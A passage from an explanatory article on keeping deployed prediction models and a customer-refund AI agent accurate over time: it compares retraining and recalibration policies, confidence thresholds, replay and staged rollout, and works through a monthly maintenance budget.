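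Rerunning the saved pilot requests on the new model would reveal the hidden loss, because the model would score 98% with the old tools and documents but 92% with the current ones. This test doesn't require the old model, which the provider may have retired.

### Retraining on a schedule or after a warning

Researchers have compared maintenance policies mostly on small prediction models, which take little compute to retrain thousands of times. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations with a simple classifier that was limited to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings and stayed fixed between them. One policy retrained it on a fixed schedule, another when recent errors passed a threshold, and a third when a statistical test detected a change in the error rate. The table shows accuracy on artificial data after the right answers began to change. Guessing would score about 50%.

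| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Statistical test | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule performed best when the change was sudden or gradual. The error threshold often reacted to noise and used up most of its retrainings before anything had changed, while the statistical test tended to miss gradual change. The error threshold performed best under repeated switching, but that difference could be due to chance.

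The result is weaker evidence against warnings in general than it seems. After a sudden change, the error threshold scored 49.3% when retraining was fast and 71.7% when it was slow, which matched the fixed schedule. It did better with slow retraining because it couldn't start a new retraining while another was in progress. A rule that enforced a minimum wait between retrainings might work just as well.

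The choice of retraining policy made almost no difference when the model also learned from every new example. On the artificial data, all the policies scored about 77%, including no retraining. But in the simulation the model received the right answer immediately after each prediction, which a business whose labels arrive late can't count on. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) also found that continuous small updates were often insufficient after a sudden change.

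Warnings of changed inputs did better in a study of malware, which changes constantly as attackers try to avoid detection. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, tested four kinds of classifier. The best averaged 84% accuracy without retraining, and regular retraining raised the four averages to between 93% and 97%. Retraining only when the inputs had changed was nearly as accurate as regular retraining and required fewer retrainings. The researchers tuned the classifiers on the test data, so a company should expect lower accuracy than these figures.

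### Small corrections

Recalibration takes less work than retraining. It leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its predicted risks, for example by halving them all if they have become twice as high as they should be. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, researchers updated models for COVID-19 patients whenever the average gap between predicted and actual risk exceeded three percentage points. Every updating method narrowed the gap by about ten percentage points compared with no updating. A single correction that shifted all the risks up or down worked almost as well as the more complex methods.

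*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* also found that any updating was better than none, and that refitting the whole model never beat recalibration. Refitting often needed much more data to do as well, because it estimates more numbers. Recalibration usually keeps patients in the same order, so it can't help much if a model has started to rank them wrongly.

Updating can also slightly harm a model. In simulations where the rate of events stayed constant, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that updated models were slightly worse calibrated than the one that was never updated. There was no real change to correct for, so the updates only reflected random variation.

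In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) studied models that choose from a list of options and give a probability for each, which lets software accept only the answers above a confidence threshold. A threshold chosen because it just met the accuracy target on a sample missed the target too often in 147 of 190 evaluations. A stricter method with a safety margin met the target in all 190.

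In the researchers' experiment with changing data, a system that decided when to retrain did no better than recalibration alone. Where the change harmed the model, rechecking the threshold in every period kept accuracy at the promised level most often, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. For the refund agent, such a check would take fairly little work. The shop could be 95% confident that at least 95% of automatic refunds are right if it graded 59 cases and found no errors, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. If it found one error, it would have to grade more cases or raise the threshold.

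### Replay, gradual release and memory checks

Companies that run agents often recommend testing each change on past cases, then releasing it to a small share of users. According to OpenAI, Intercom tests new models on transcripts of real support conversations, then compares them with the old ones in live trials. Reid's team adds every false answer that a customer reports to its test cases. When Fin was new, Intercom gave it to only some of its customers. The resolution rate was above 25% and there was no adverse reaction, so Intercom extended it to most customers within weeks.

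Reid trusts live trials more than replay because no replay has fully matched real use. His team found that slower answers almost always led to more resolutions, perhaps because customers thought the agent had worked harder. A replay can't capture this effect because no customer is waiting for the answer. A live trial can mislead too, since a longer answer may lead to more resolutions only because it takes longer to arrive.

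None of these accounts measures how many failures the precautions prevented, so the case for them rests on practitioners' advice and some arithmetic. If a new version doubled the refund agent's error rate to 16%, using it for every request would cause 800 extra errors a month, while using it for 1% of requests would cause eight. But 1% is only 100 requests a month, so it would take four months to collect the roughly 405 graded cases needed to detect a fall in the success rate to 88%. With 10% of requests, it would take under two weeks. Intercom tries to detect changes of a tenth of a percentage point, which takes about 3.5 million conversations per version, so a small company can't copy its methods.

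Lorica says that at the taxi company Lyft, staff who know customer support write the prompts for simple problems, engineers review them and build automatic checks, and data scientists run the tests. Reid warns against writing a separate prompt for each customer, which he calls technical debt. Once a prompt has about 50 special cases, he prefers to train the model to handle them. Neither company has published a comparison of its approach with an alternative.

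Checking what an agent stores in memory has better experimental support, since all three agents in Xiong and colleagues' study did best when they stored only correct results. But a working business would have to pay someone to check the results.

### A maintenance budget for the refund agent

Suppose staff time costs £20 an hour, and a person takes six minutes to handle a refund request. The agent's supplier charges 80p per request, about what Intercom charges. Each error costs £5, and staff make half as many errors as the agent. Maintenance means grading 50 decisions a week, 30 hours of an engineer's time at £60 an hour, and replaying the 300 saved requests three times before each of the month's two changes. The 30 hours are a guess, because the companies described here don't publish comparable figures.

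| Monthly cost at 10,000 requests | Staff only | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Handling | £20,000 | £8,000 |
| Errors | £2,000 | £4,000 |
| Grading (11 hours) | – | £217 |
| Repairs (30 hours) | – | £1,800 |
| Replay (1,800 runs) | – | £1,440 |
| Total | £22,000 | £15,457 |

A pilot that compared only handling costs would show savings of £12,000 a month, but the shop saves about £6,500. If a supervisor also checked every decision and caught 90% of the errors, the savings would fall to about £140. Without the supervisor, they would disappear if repairs took 139 hours a month, a little less than one full-time engineer works.

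Volume matters because maintenance costs about the same however many requests an agent handles. The agent saves £1 per request before maintenance, so it needs about 3,500 requests a month to cover its upkeep. A company with ten small agents may have to pay for ten sets of repairs. Buying from a supplier spreads part of the cost across its customers. Intercom's AI team grew from 10 to 55 people in about two and a half years, but it serves thousands of customers.

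The result also depends heavily on how much it costs for a person to handle a request. Sacra's *Fin Turns Help Docs Into Agents*, an investment research report, puts the cost of a human-handled case at roughly $10 to $15. If the shop's staff cost £10 per request, the agent would save £9 each time, and the savings from fewer than 400 requests a month would cover its maintenance.

Maintenance must also prevent enough errors to be worth its cost. Suppose accuracy would fall by half a percentage point a month without maintenance and hold steady with it. The extra errors would cost £250 in the first month and £500 in the second, and would not exceed the £3,457 maintenance bill until month 14. A shop whose errors cost little and whose accuracy declines slowly could reasonably do less maintenance than this budget allows.

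If each error cost £20, the monthly cost of the decline would grow by £1,000 every month, and maintenance would be worth its price from month four. But at £20 an error, the agent's higher error rate would reduce its savings before maintenance to £4,000 a month. Maintenance would leave the shop about £540 of that, and without it the monthly savings would be gone after four months.
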